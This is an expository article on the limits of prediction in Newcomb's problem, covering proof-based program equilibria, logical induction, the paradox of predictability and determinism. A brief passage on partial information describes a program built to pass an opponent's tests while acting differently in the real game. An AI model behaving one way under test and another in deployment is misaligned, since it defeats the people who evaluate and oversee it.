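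Löb's theorem seems to create a proof from nothing. The theorem's proof uses Kurt Gödel's technique for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. Let Ψ be a sentence that means "if Ψ has a proof, then P".

1. If Ψ has a proof, Peano arithmetic can verify that proof, so it also proves □Ψ. Ψ and □Ψ together imply P, so P has a proof too. This gives □Ψ → □P.
2. The theorem assumes that □P → P, so □Ψ → P.
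3. That is exactly what Ψ means, so we have now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ holds, and P follows from step 2.

The self-reference replaces the endless series in which one program proves that the other proves that the first proves, and so on.

The theorem can also be used to prove mutual defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers a program, here called CupodBot, that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with defection in place of cooperation, even though CupodBot seems more likely to cooperate than FairBot. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains how circular proofs can also lead a program to take $5 when it could have had $10, if it reasons about its own choice.

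FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn it 3 points instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It searches for this extra proof in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the added axiom to prove this about opponents like FairBot, because FairBot defects only when its search fails, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that a search through all its own proofs will fail.

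### Proofs of limited length

FairBot in this form could never run on a computer, because it would have to check infinitely many proofs before concluding that none of them works. Critch's FairBot checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them works, so it always finishes.

Critch and colleagues point out that if k is 10 characters, a program cannot even prove that an opponent whose only instruction is to defect will defect. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough.

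Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f(k) grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. In a well-designed system, any f(k) that grows faster than the logarithm of k is enough. For FairBot, f(k) is k.

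The logarithm comes from the number of digits in k. Most of the proof is the same for every k, but it also has to include k itself. A billion has only ten digits, so a limit of a billion characters leaves plenty of room for a proof that includes that number a few times. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value.

Critch shows that any two programs with large enough limits will cooperate, even if their code and limits differ, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Each program's limit must include an allowance that grows with the length of the other's code.

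A short proof may still be very hard to find. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, far too many for any computer to check. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order, so two programs that both try the correct proof first will cooperate in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two such programs could run on an ordinary computer if they searched promising proofs first, but leave this as an open problem.

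For a Newcomb predictor, such a proof is one more shortcut that it can find in advance and then use on many agents.

### Simulation with a random exit

Two programs could also forecast each other's choices by simulation. But if each begins by running the other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever chooses. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that has a small probability ε of cooperating without running the other. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies its choice.

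When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one happens to cooperate without starting a new one. Each simulation above it then copies that choice, back up to the original program, so both programs always cooperate. If ε is 0.01, the chain contains 100 runs on average, and fewer than 1% of chains are longer than 500 runs. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

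The drawback of the random exit is that Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε even against a program that always defects. In the game above, the defector then earns 1 + 2ε points on average, or 1.02 if ε is 0.01. This is still much less than the 2 points it could earn by cooperating.

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions another weakness, long run times. The chain stays manageable only if each run starts at most one more. If both programs ran two simulations whenever they did not exit, then with an ε of 0.01 the number of runs would nearly double at each level, and most games would never finish.

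| Method | What the program needs | Cost | When it cooperates | Risk from a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing texts | The other program's exact text | One reading | With exact copies | None |
| Searching for a proof | The text, and formal rules for what code does | From one quick check to an impossibly long search | If it finds a proof that the other will cooperate | None, if the proof system is sound |
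| Simulating with a random exit | A copy it can run, and a source of chance | About 1/ε runs against a similar program | With programs that cooperate with it | Cooperates with probability ε |

Researchers disagree about which of the last two methods takes less computation. Oesterheld considers simulation more efficient than proof. Critch and colleagues think a proof search could be quicker if it first tried hypotheses that might resolve the circularity in the programs' reasoning about each other.

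Simulation has a clear advantage when the code is hard to understand. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values. But anyone with a copy can run it. People are harder to predict by either method, because nobody can read or copy a person's "code". *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot result a proof of concept and notes that programs can be transparent to each other in a way that humans cannot.

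The two kinds of program can also cooperate with each other. When FairBot meets Oesterheld's program, a proof that both will cooperate would make FairBot cooperate. Oesterheld's program would then cooperate too, whether it exits at random or copies FairBot. Since it can be proved that such a proof would lead both to cooperate, Löb's theorem implies that they do.

### Forecasting a search that fails

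Löb's theorem helps forecast that a proof search will succeed. Forecasting that one will fail is harder, but a recent paper makes progress. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that when FairBot meets CupodBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. The two programs look the same except that cooperation and defection are swapped. The swap does not extend to the proof checker, however, so one search might succeed while the other fails.

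*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its axioms specify that one action stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. Exchanging the actions throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, so FairBot's and CupodBot's searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a program that defects against it, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action, with FairBot defecting and CupodBot cooperating.

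This holds for every limit k, including limits at which no computer could complete either search, so a predictor can forecast both searches without reproducing the steps of either. The result applies to Duclaux and colleagues' own proof system, and other systems might not have the same symmetry.

They verified it in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code. Lean checks every step, so a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model found it.

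Duclaux and colleagues also describe a case they could not settle. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. FairBot is not CupodBot, so the search must fail and CupodTrollBot will cooperate with FairBot. We can see this at once, but to cooperate, FairBot must find a proof of at most k characters that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same limit, will fail. It isn't known whether a proof that short exists. If it does, both programs cooperate, and if it doesn't, FairBot defects.

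Some proofs of this kind are certainly too long to fit within the limit. Suppose a program searches for a proof, of up to k characters, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. A sound proof system therefore has no such proof, so the search fails and the program defects. A predictor with a larger limit could find a proof that the program defects.

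### Seeing only part of the code

In the standard version of these games, each program reads the other's complete text. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a list of the programs their opponent might be, each with a probability. Such a program adds up the probabilities of the listed programs that it can prove would cooperate, and it cooperates if the total is high enough. A defector can exploit this rule, because the actual opponent may not be one of the programs proven to cooperate.

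They also prove a limit on what partial information can achieve. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. Then, as long as the players do not choose their programs at random, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as if the programs had no information about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

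In their example, an opponent sees only how a program behaves on certain tests, so the player can substitute a program that passes those tests but behaves differently in the real game. Similarly, a Newcomb predictor could test an agent on a thousand practice problems and still be wrong if the agent's code contains a separate rule for real money. Reading the few lines that contain that rule would help the predictor more than all the tests.

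*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of the other player's code. A language model can interpret code even when nobody has found a proof of what the code will do, but its interpretation may be wrong, so this approach lacks the guarantee that makes FairBot safe.

### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

None of these ways of reading code helps much with the agent whose choice depends on the trillionth digit of π. Without a shortcut, a predictor who lacks time to calculate the digit can at best assign probabilities to its possible values.

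Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a calculation's result, because it requires every provable statement to have probability 1. As *Inductive Coherence* (2016) explains, a reasoner that only approximates this ideal might assign arbitrary probabilities to the result until it had a proof. It might therefore have to run the calculation before its probabilities were useful.

*Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all mathematical statements and improves them over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain the idea with a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day. The reasoner is a logical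 inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

For example, suppose that agent n in a series calculates for 2ⁿ steps and then one-boxes. The reasoner must set a price for "agent n one-boxes" on day n, long before it could finish running that agent. If it kept setting the price at $0.60, a trader could buy one share, wait for that agent to finish, collect $1 and then buy a share in a later agent. The trader would gain $0.40 each time, so its total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices for these agents must therefore approach $1, which means it learns to forecast their choices faster than it can run them.

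If a series has no pattern that a fast method could exploit, a logical inductor's probabilities settle at the right frequencies. For example, if late digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor will eventually assign about 10% probability to each one being a 7.

These guarantees apply only in the long run. The definition rules out unlimited profits but allows any finite amount. If the reasoner set the price at $0.60 for the first million agents and got every later price right, a trader could make $400,000 and no more, and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor. Changing its price for any one statement on any one day to any value between $0 and $1 would not break the rule either. A Newcomb predictor has to forecast one choice by a deadline, and logical induction does not guarantee that this forecast will be good. With a long series of similar agents, the forecasts will eventually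 become good, but the definition does not limit how long this takes.

Good probabilities also don't guarantee a high R. Suppose each agent one-boxes unless a certain distant digit of π is a 7. A logical inductor will eventually give every agent the same 90% chance of one-boxing, which doesn't help a predictor tell the one-boxers from the two-boxers. If the predictor is equally accurate on both groups, its accuracy is at most 0.5.

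## Agents who learn, compute or randomise against the prediction

An agent who wants to prove a forecast wrong can cause trouble even for a predictor with plenty of data and time. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls people contrapredictive if they value surprising the predictor more than any difference between their options. He thought this motive was common in cards, business, love and war. Someone with this motive might read the forecast, work it out independently, or let a coin decide.

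### The paradox of predictability

Suppose a predictor has to write down at noon whether a voter will vote yes or no that evening. The voter reads the note and always does the opposite. Let P be the forecast and A the vote, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The voter's habit means that A = not-P, but the forecast is correct only if P = A. A correct forecast would therefore have to satisfy this equation:

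P = not-P

Neither value works. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, because it seems to arise even if the world is deterministic and the predictor knows everything about the voter.

Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, defends an analysis that he and Stefaan Cuypers published in 2010. They supposed that the predictor writes 0 whenever it cannot find a correct answer. At noon it writes 0, and in the evening the voter reads this and votes yes. The initial state and the laws fix both events. Anyone who knows how the predictor and the voter work can foresee them, and so can the predictor. But if the predictor wrote down that the vote would be yes, the voter would vote no.

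An external predictor can easily forecast the vote. Let S₀ be the initial state, let g and h be the functions by which the laws determine the note and the vote, and let P* be the external predictor's forecast.

| | External predictor | Embedded predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What the laws fix about the note | P = g(S₀) | P = g(S₀) |
| What the laws fix about the vote | A = h(S₀) | A = h(S₀) |
| What a correct forecast requires | P* = A | P = A |

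The external predictor has three equations and three unknowns, so there is always a solution, which here is P = 0, A = 1 and P* = 1. The embedded predictor has three equations but only two unknowns. The laws already fix both unknowns, so they need not be equal.

Rummens now thinks it may be better to drop the external predictor, since it is unclear what powers such a being could have. He points out that the embedded predictor can store the right answer, 1, in its memory while writing 0 on the note. A correct forecast can therefore exist physically inside the world, as long as the voter doesn't find out about it.

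A voter who always obeyed the note would cause the opposite problem, because A would equal P and any forecast would come true. Rummens and Cuypers expected most people to be somewhere in between. Someone might usually go along with forecasts but reject one on learning that the predictor was trying to manipulate them. A deterministic agent could be this selective, and so could a simple machine.

Published forecasts about groups can also come true. Scriven discusses the social scientist Herbert Simon's result that pollsters can sometimes allow for the effect of their own announcement. Suppose some voters like to support the underdog, so that if pollsters forecast x% for a candidate, the candidate gets (70 − x/4)%. A forecast of 56% would then be right, because 70 − 56/4 = 56.

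This doesn't always work. In an example of the kind Scriven describes, 52% of voters support a candidate, but supporters making up 4% of all voters will switch sides if the forecast shows the candidate winning. Any forecast above 50% leads to a result of 48%, and any other forecast leads to 52%, so no forecast is right. A yes-or-no forecast about one person is similar, because there is no value between yes and no at which the forecast and the outcome could match.

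### When the agent works out the forecast

Scriven's main argument applies even if the forecast stays secret. He supposed that a contrapredictive agent knows all the information the predictor is using and has time to work out what follows from it. If that information implied that the agent would choose a certain option, the agent could work this out and would choose something else. The information therefore cannot imply a true forecast. Scriven wrote that "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," meaning that secrecy doesn't help if the predictor has no correct forecast to keep secret.

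He concluded that either determinism is false or it doesn't make everything predictable in principle. Rummens and Cuypers thought he had confused two questions. In a deterministic world, enough information about the initial state always implies what the agent will do. But a predictor inside that world may still be unable to work out the choice without changing it, or without the agent repeating the calculation and acting against it.

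Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, argue that Scriven relies on a hidden premise about computing power. The amount of calculation the predictor needs depends on how much the agent does, and the reverse is also true. Suppose each must do at least one step more than the other to finish. If the predictor can do p steps and the agent a steps, then:

- the predictor finishes only if p ≥ a + 1
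- the agent finishes only if a ≥ p + 1

A predictor with 1,001 steps can forecast the choice of an agent with 1,000, but an agent with 1,002 steps can work out what that predictor will forecast. Whatever their step limits, they can't both finish these calculations. The predictor's forecast is right if it finishes. Otherwise it has to guess, and its failure shows only that it needed more computing power.

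Scriven's argument requires that the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. They grant that for every predictor there could be an agent who defeats it, but not that a single agent could defeat every possible predictor. An agent with no limit on its calculations might defeat them all, but if the predictor had no limit either, the two could go on calculating forever, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

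Their objection doesn't apply to the voter, who needs only enough computing power to read the note and do the opposite. A very fast predictor could try to avoid being contradicted by waiting until the voter had no time to react, but Rummens and Cuypers ruled this out by fixing the time of the forecast well before the vote. Ismael agrees that speed is irrelevant once the predictor has to reveal its forecast, because the forecast reaches the agent before the agent acts.

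An agent who has to work out the forecast also needs to know what data and method the predictor uses. Scriven accepts that guessing these wrongly can make the forecast come true. For example, an agent might decide to two-box because she believes the predictor has read her diary, which suggests she will one-box. If the predictor has seen only her exam results, which suggest she will two-box, its forecast will be right.

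A predictor with a good record and an unknown method is in a strong position, because the agent may have every reason to trust the record but no way to repeat the calculation. Scriven thought that such a predictor could succeed only as long as its method remained unknown. Even if the method is known, an agent who has two options and always tries to do the opposite of what is predicted cannot defy both of two predictors who disagree, because one of them has to be right.

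### Causal loops and undecidable questions

Ismael compares the revealed forecast to a time travel puzzle by the philosopher John Earman. A rocket launches a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch turns on only if a sensor detects the probe arriving. If the rocket launches the probe, the sensor detects it and the switch turns on, so the rocket doesn't launch it. If the rocket doesn't launch the probe, the switch stays off, so the rocket launches it.

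A predictor who knew enough to be certain of the future could bring information about an event into that event's past, where a device could use it to prevent the event. Time travel raises a similar problem, and stories about it usually avoid contradiction by supposing that something always goes wrong. For example, a man who tries to kill his grandfather slips on a banana peel, or his gun jams. Ismael thinks it would be surprising if ordinary deterministic laws needed such coincidences. In her view they don't, because no predictor embedded in the world it predicts could have complete information.

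This explains why there is no loop, but not why the forecast about the voter fails. The predictor may know everything relevant about the voter and still be unable to write a correct note. Ismael's separate explanation is that the forecast is one of the causes of the event. To forecast the vote, the predictor first has to forecast its own note, and each answer gives it a reason to change the note. She imagines asking a machine whether it is about to display "no". Neither "yes" nor "no" would be correct, but both would be correct if we asked whether it is about to display "yes".

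In 2021 the philosopher Victor Gijsbers gave another diagnosis, claiming that undecidability is behind every case of the paradox, and constructed an example that depends on it. A kind of question is undecidable if no general method can answer every question of that kind. Turing proved, for instance, that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. The program Contrary from Lloyd's argument fits Gijsbers's diagnosis, since it defeats any method meant to forecast all programs.

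Rummens replies that in some clear cases, including the voter's, everyone can work out what will happen. The predictor will write 0 and the voter will vote yes, and no calculation runs forever. If the predictor instead refused to answer, or picked its answer by a deterministic procedure that looks random, it would still fail to give a correct forecast, and anyone who knew the procedure could foresee the result. He accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct, but thinks it depends on artificial conditions and has little relevance to how people deal with each other.

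The voter's case seems to refute the claim that undecidability is behind every version of the paradox, because the voter only has to reverse one of two symbols. Undecidability is not the main obstacle in Newcomb's problem either, since the agent has to choose eventually.

### Closed and transparent boxes

An agent in the standard Newcomb's problem cannot see the forecast. If the agent has no other way to learn it, and filling the box changes nothing else that affects the choice, the agent will do the same thing whichever forecast the predictor makes. One of the two forecasts is therefore correct, though the predictor may be unable to find out which. The forecast hidden by the closed box is like the answer stored in the predictor's memory, which can be correct because the voter never reads it.

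If both boxes are transparent, the agent can see the forecast and respond to it in one of four ways.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Correct forecast | What the agent can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | One-boxing | $1,000,000 if full, $0 if empty |
| Two-box | Two-box | Two-boxing | $1,001,000 if full, $1,000 if empty |
| One-box | Two-box | Either | $1,000,000 if full, $1,000 if empty |
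| Two-box | One-box | None | $1,001,000 if full, $0 if empty |

Agents who always do the same thing are as predictable with transparent boxes as with a closed one. An agent who one-boxes only when the box is full makes either forecast come true. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor can control such an agent by deciding which forecast to reveal. For example, a predictor who wanted to save money could always leave the box empty and still be right.

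The agent who two-boxes only when the box is full makes every forecast false. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a predictor facing this agent cannot both be accurate and share its forecast. They compare the problem to drawing a map of an unfinished road when the builders will look at the map and build the road somewhere else. Neal considers transparent versions of Newcomb's problem "not entirely coherent" and says that supporters of both EDT and CDT widely think it rational to take both boxes in them.

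An agent who cares only about money has no reason to defy both forecasts. Taking both boxes when the second is full gains $1,000, but taking only the second box when it is empty means leaving with nothing instead of $1,000. An agent would do that only if proving the predictor wrong were worth more than $1,000 to them, which may be true of some people. If 5% of agents would defy any forecast they could see, no predictor with transparent boxes could be right about more than 95% of all agents.

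Closing the box may not be enough to keep the forecast secret. Rummens warns that using a forecast, even secretly, can give it away, because the agent might notice the effects. For example, filling the box with a million dollars in $100 notes adds about 10 kg, so an agent who nudged the box would know whether the money was there. If a contrapredictive agent has a 10% chance of finding out the forecast from such effects, the predictor can be right about that agent at most 90% of the time.

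### Agents who can simulate the predictor

Hiding the money is also useless if the agent can calculate what the predictor did. Gary Drescher described a problem of this kind, now known as "agent simulates predictor". Suppose the predictor and the agent are both programs. The predictor has a minute to make its forecast, while the agent has an hour to choose and a copy of the predictor's code and data.

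1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns whether the box is full.
2. It takes both boxes, because this is worth $1,000 more in either case.
3. The predictor, which read the agent's code before filling the box, had noticed that the agent would take both boxes whatever it learned. It therefore left the box empty.

The agent leaves with $1,000. A slower agent that couldn't run the predictor might one-box because it knows the predictor is usually right. If the predictor could tell from the slower agent's code that it would one-box, it would put the million in the box. The faster agent's extra computing power would then have cost it $999,000.

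A fast agent doesn't have to use its speed this way. If it were programmed to one-box without running the predictor, it would get the million too. But once an agent has calculated what is in the box, EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes, as they do when the boxes are transparent.

The predictor in this example doesn't have time to simulate the agent. It is still right because the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result of its long calculation, as with the program that calculates a trillion digits of π and then ignores them. A predictor can therefore forecast the choice of an agent with far more computing power than it has.

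Vladimir Slepnev devised a formal model in which the agent and the predictor are both programs that search for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. The predictor tries to prove what the agent will do. It fills the box if it proves that the agent will one-box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

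In this model the agent searches all the proofs in Peano arithmetic. The predictor searches only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. There are two possibilities:

- **The box is full.** The agent can prove this by going through the predictor's search one step at a time. It then has a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, so it takes both boxes.
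- **The box is empty.** The agent can prove this in the same way. It finds no proof of more than $1,000, but it does find a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,000, so it takes both boxes.

ZFC has a short proof that the agent will two-box in either case. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

The result changes if the two programs swap search methods, so that the agent searches short proofs in ZFC and the predictor searches all the proofs in Peano arithmetic. The agent can now prove that it will one-box exactly when the predictor has a proof that it will, so one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. The agent finds no proof that it can get $1,001,000, so it one-boxes. Because the agent's search is finite, the predictor can prove what the agent will do by following the search to the end, and it fills the box.

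| Agent's search | Predictor's search | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in Peano arithmetic | Short proofs in ZFC | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Short proofs in ZFC | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |

The agent with the unlimited search ends up with less money. But the swap changes the axioms as well as the length of the search, so the comparison does not show that computing power alone explains the result. This agent also cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. One could argue that the agent is right to two-box, since it has no proof that the predictor is reliable.

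Both forecasts in the model are correct, but they would not be if the agent ran the predictor and did the opposite, as Scriven imagined. The predictor would find no proof of what such an agent would do, because the agent would make any such proof's conclusion false, so it would leave the box empty by default. The agent would work this out and take only the empty box, which would prove the predictor wrong but cost the agent the $1,000 in the other box.

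### Agents who leave the choice to chance

A contrapredictive agent who cannot work out the forecast can still choose at random. If the agent picks among n options with equal probability, the predictor would be right only once in n times on average. Scriven calculates that, if surprising the predictor is worth u, knowing the forecast and choosing something else would beat randomising by u/n on average. With two options, tossing a coin gives the agent an average of u/2, half of what the agent would get by knowing the forecast.

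When Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem, he stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomises. Neal thinks this restriction is unmotivated. He says that randomising is a common strategy in games, and that it would be odd to leave the box empty because the agent's reasoning involved logarithms.

One possible motive for Nozick's rule is that, without it, an agent could gain by randomising. Suppose the predictor knows how likely an agent is to one-box and always forecasts the likelier choice. An agent who one-boxes with probability 0.51 would always find the million, and 49% of the time would take the extra $1,000 as well. The agent would average $1,000,490, compared with $1,000,000 for a reliable one-boxer, and the predictor would be right only 51% of the time.

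Neal mentions a different rule, which he attributes to Aaronson. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor puts the million in the box with probability p. The agent's average payoff is then:

p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

The agent's expected payoff is highest when p, the probability of one-boxing, is 1, so the agent can't gain by being slightly unreliable. EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so the two theories still disagree. The forecast is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8 and 0.5 when p is 0.5.

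Randomising also changes what the predictor's accuracy means to the agent. In an example by Neal, half of all agents one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but cannot foresee how any individual's randomising will turn out. It forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. Out of 1,000 agents, the results would be:

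| | Agents who one-box | Agents who two-box | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box with probability 0.8 | 400 | 100 | Full |
| One-box with probability 0.2 | 100 | 400 | Empty |

The forecast is right for 400 of the 500 one-boxers and 400 of the 500 two-boxers, so R is 0.8 for both. But an agent who has decided to one-box with probability 0.8 and knows how the predictor works can deduce that the box is full. The forecast is then right if the agent one-boxes and wrong if the agent two-boxes, so its overall chance of being right is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

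This violates Neal's condition that nothing the agent knows should change the accuracy they expect for either choice. For agents who randomise, Neal considers a weaker condition, which requires only that the overall chance of a correct forecast stay at R. He thinks most agents have no reason to randomise in the standard problem, since each of the usual arguments favours one choice.

Randomness in this sense depends on what the predictor knows. In a deterministic world, the initial state fixes how a coin lands, so an agent who tosses one only adds the coin to what the predictor has to know. Scriven accepts that dice are predictable in principle, but says this is of no interest to a working scientist. He also thinks people can easily invent mental procedures as unpredictable as a roulette wheel for picking a digit. An agent who wanted to be surer of being unpredictable could use a quantum device,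 whose results no predictor could foresee on the standard view of quantum theory.

### How secrecy, computing power and chance limit accuracy

These limits can combine. Suppose a contrapredictive agent has probability L of finding out the forecast, whether by seeing it or by calculating it, and then does the opposite. Otherwise the agent one-boxes with probability p, using a method whose result the predictor cannot foresee. The predictor's highest possible accuracy for this agent is:

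(1 − L) × the larger of p and 1 − p

If L is 0.05 and p is 0.9, the limit is 0.855. If the agent tosses a fair coin, the limit is at most 0.5, however well the predictor keeps its secret. The forecast can be certain only if L is 0 and p is 0 or 1.

L stays at zero only if the box reveals nothing about the forecast and the agent can't repeat the predictor's calculation before choosing, for lack of the data, the method or the computing power. The predictor doesn't need these conditions for agents who would do the same thing whatever they learned, such as Drescher's fast two-boxer, because they can know the forecast and still make it come true.

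How much chance limits a predictor's accuracy depends on how many agents randomise. Suppose that 10% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers chose by tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor could not foresee, and that it predicts half of these agents correctly in each group. If it predicts 95% of the other agents in each group correctly, its accuracy for each group is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

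## Whether Newcomb's problem is consistent with deterministic physics

An agent who doesn't randomise and never learns the forecast cannot deliberately defy it, so a very accurate predictor seems possible in a deterministic world. Some philosophers have nevertheless argued that Newcomb's problem is incoherent.

### Charges of incoherence

In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie concluded that "no conceivable kind of situation" fits everything the problem naturally seems to specify. Neal reports a second complaint, that it is "idle" to ask what agents should do if their existing character already determines their choice. Mackie objected less to cases in which character doesn't rigidly determine the choice, so that the predictor can't be perfectly accurate.

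The first complaint covers every conceivable case, so one coherent case would refute it. Such cases are easy to find if the agent can be a program. For example, a predictor could read the program's code, see that it will one-box, and put the million in the box. The program then one-boxes, and deterministic laws can govern all of this without contradiction. The complaint is stronger if the agent has to be a person with a real choice, which raises Mackie's second point.

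The forum post *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* describes a student who makes a similar mistake about an exam. She thinks determinism has already fixed her result, so she might as well go to the beach instead of studying. But if the initial state fixes her result, it also fixes whether she studies, which partly determines her result. An agent's deliberation is likewise one of the steps by which the initial state leads to a choice, even if a predictor can skip those steps.

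Neal reports that James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, argued in 2018 that freedom of choice is compatible with the conditions of Newcomb's problem. One of Joyce's five conditions corresponds to Neal's requirement that agents remain free to reconsider after the predictor has filled the boxes. Neal means "free" in the ordinary sense, which doesn't require indeterminism.

Joyce had already answered Richard Jeffrey's related worry that agents in Newcomb's problem cannot regard their deliberate choices as causes of outcomes, and so cannot see themselves as choosing freely. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) replies that people's beliefs about what they are about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of their doing it. If a psychological profile makes an agent 95% confident that she will two-box, but she then makes up her mind to one-box, her decision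 is better evidence about her next act than the profile was. This remains true even if the laws fixed her decision long ago, because she doesn't know which decision they fixed. Joyce's reply gives her a reason to deliberate, but it doesn't show that she could do something the initial state and the laws rule out.

By contrast, Wolfgang Spohn held in 2011 that agents have in effect decided before the forecast, and that thinking about the question later only reveals the view they already had. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a quite different view. Determinism allows for this, since the same initial state can lead someone to favour two-boxing in the morning and one-boxing in the afternoon. A predictor who relied on the morning's opinion would then be wrong.

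José Luis Bermúdez was not convinced that Mackie had covered every conceivable case. In 2018 he asked for one fully described decision problem and an explanation of how a rational agent could have the probabilities it requires. Neal offers his scheme for sorting people into groups as an answer.

David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argued in 2011 that the problem is underspecified, because its description fits two different games. In one, the forecast depends statistically on the choice, as the definition of R requires. In the other, they are independent. Neal objects that the second game leaves out the problem's defining feature, the predictor's skill. A predictor in that game could be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers only by being right half the time. The case for two-boxing also doesn't depend on the second game, because supporters of CDT can accept that the choice is evidence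 about the forecast, as long as it doesn't cause the forecast.

### If the agent had chosen differently

Determinism causes a more serious difficulty when the agent compares the two options. Suppose the initial state and the laws lead Ruth to one-box, and she wins $1,000,000. To work out how much she would have won by taking both boxes, we have to imagine either a different past or a broken law, because no possible world with the same initial state and laws contains that choice.

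In 2016, the philosopher Cian Dorr considered a person who didn't blink a moment ago and asked what would have been different if they had. Under deterministic physics, either the whole past or the laws of nature would have been different, and the two seem equally strange. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that this is a problem for the classic version of causal decision theory (CDT), which tells agents to choose an option that would have a good outcome if they chose it.

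On David Lewis's account, if Ruth had taken both boxes, the past would have been the same until shortly before her choice. Then a "small miracle" would have occurred, such as the firing of one neuron in her brain that didn't actually fire. The predictor would already have filled the opaque box, so the million would still be there.

The other answer keeps the laws and changes the initial state, which changes the history that follows. A predictor that reads the complete initial state and never errs would then have forecast two-boxing and left the opaque box empty.

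| What actually happens | Other choice | Payoff with the same past and a small miracle | Payoff with the same laws and a different initial state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, for $1,000,000 | Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxing, for $1,000 | One-boxing | $0 | $1,000,000 |

With the past held fixed, both agents do $1,000 better by two-boxing. With the laws held fixed, both do $999,000 better by one-boxing.

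*Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* argues that the second answer doesn't let Ruth's choice change the box in the past, though it may seem to. On the paper's account, we change the past only when we construct the imagined world, and inside that world causes still come before their effects.

Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* why determinism is awkward for causal decision theory (CDT). Agents have no causal control over other people's past actions or the laws of nature, so CDT seems to require holding both fixed while comparing options. But under determinism, agents can't hold all of the past and all of the laws fixed and still consider a different choice.

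### How the predictor's method matters

If the predictor reads only coarse facts, the contents of the opaque box may be the same whichever choice the agent makes, even with the laws of physics held fixed. Suppose the predictor knows only that Ruth belongs to a group in which 55% of people one-box, and it forecasts one-boxing for all of them. Some histories that obey the actual laws throughout have initial states that differ from the actual one only in details the predictor didn't read. In some of these, Ruth belongs to the same group and gets the same forecast, but takes both boxes and wins $1,001,000.

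If a predictor reads the complete initial state and never errs, in every lawful history where Ruth chooses differently, the reading, the forecast and the amount in the box are also different.

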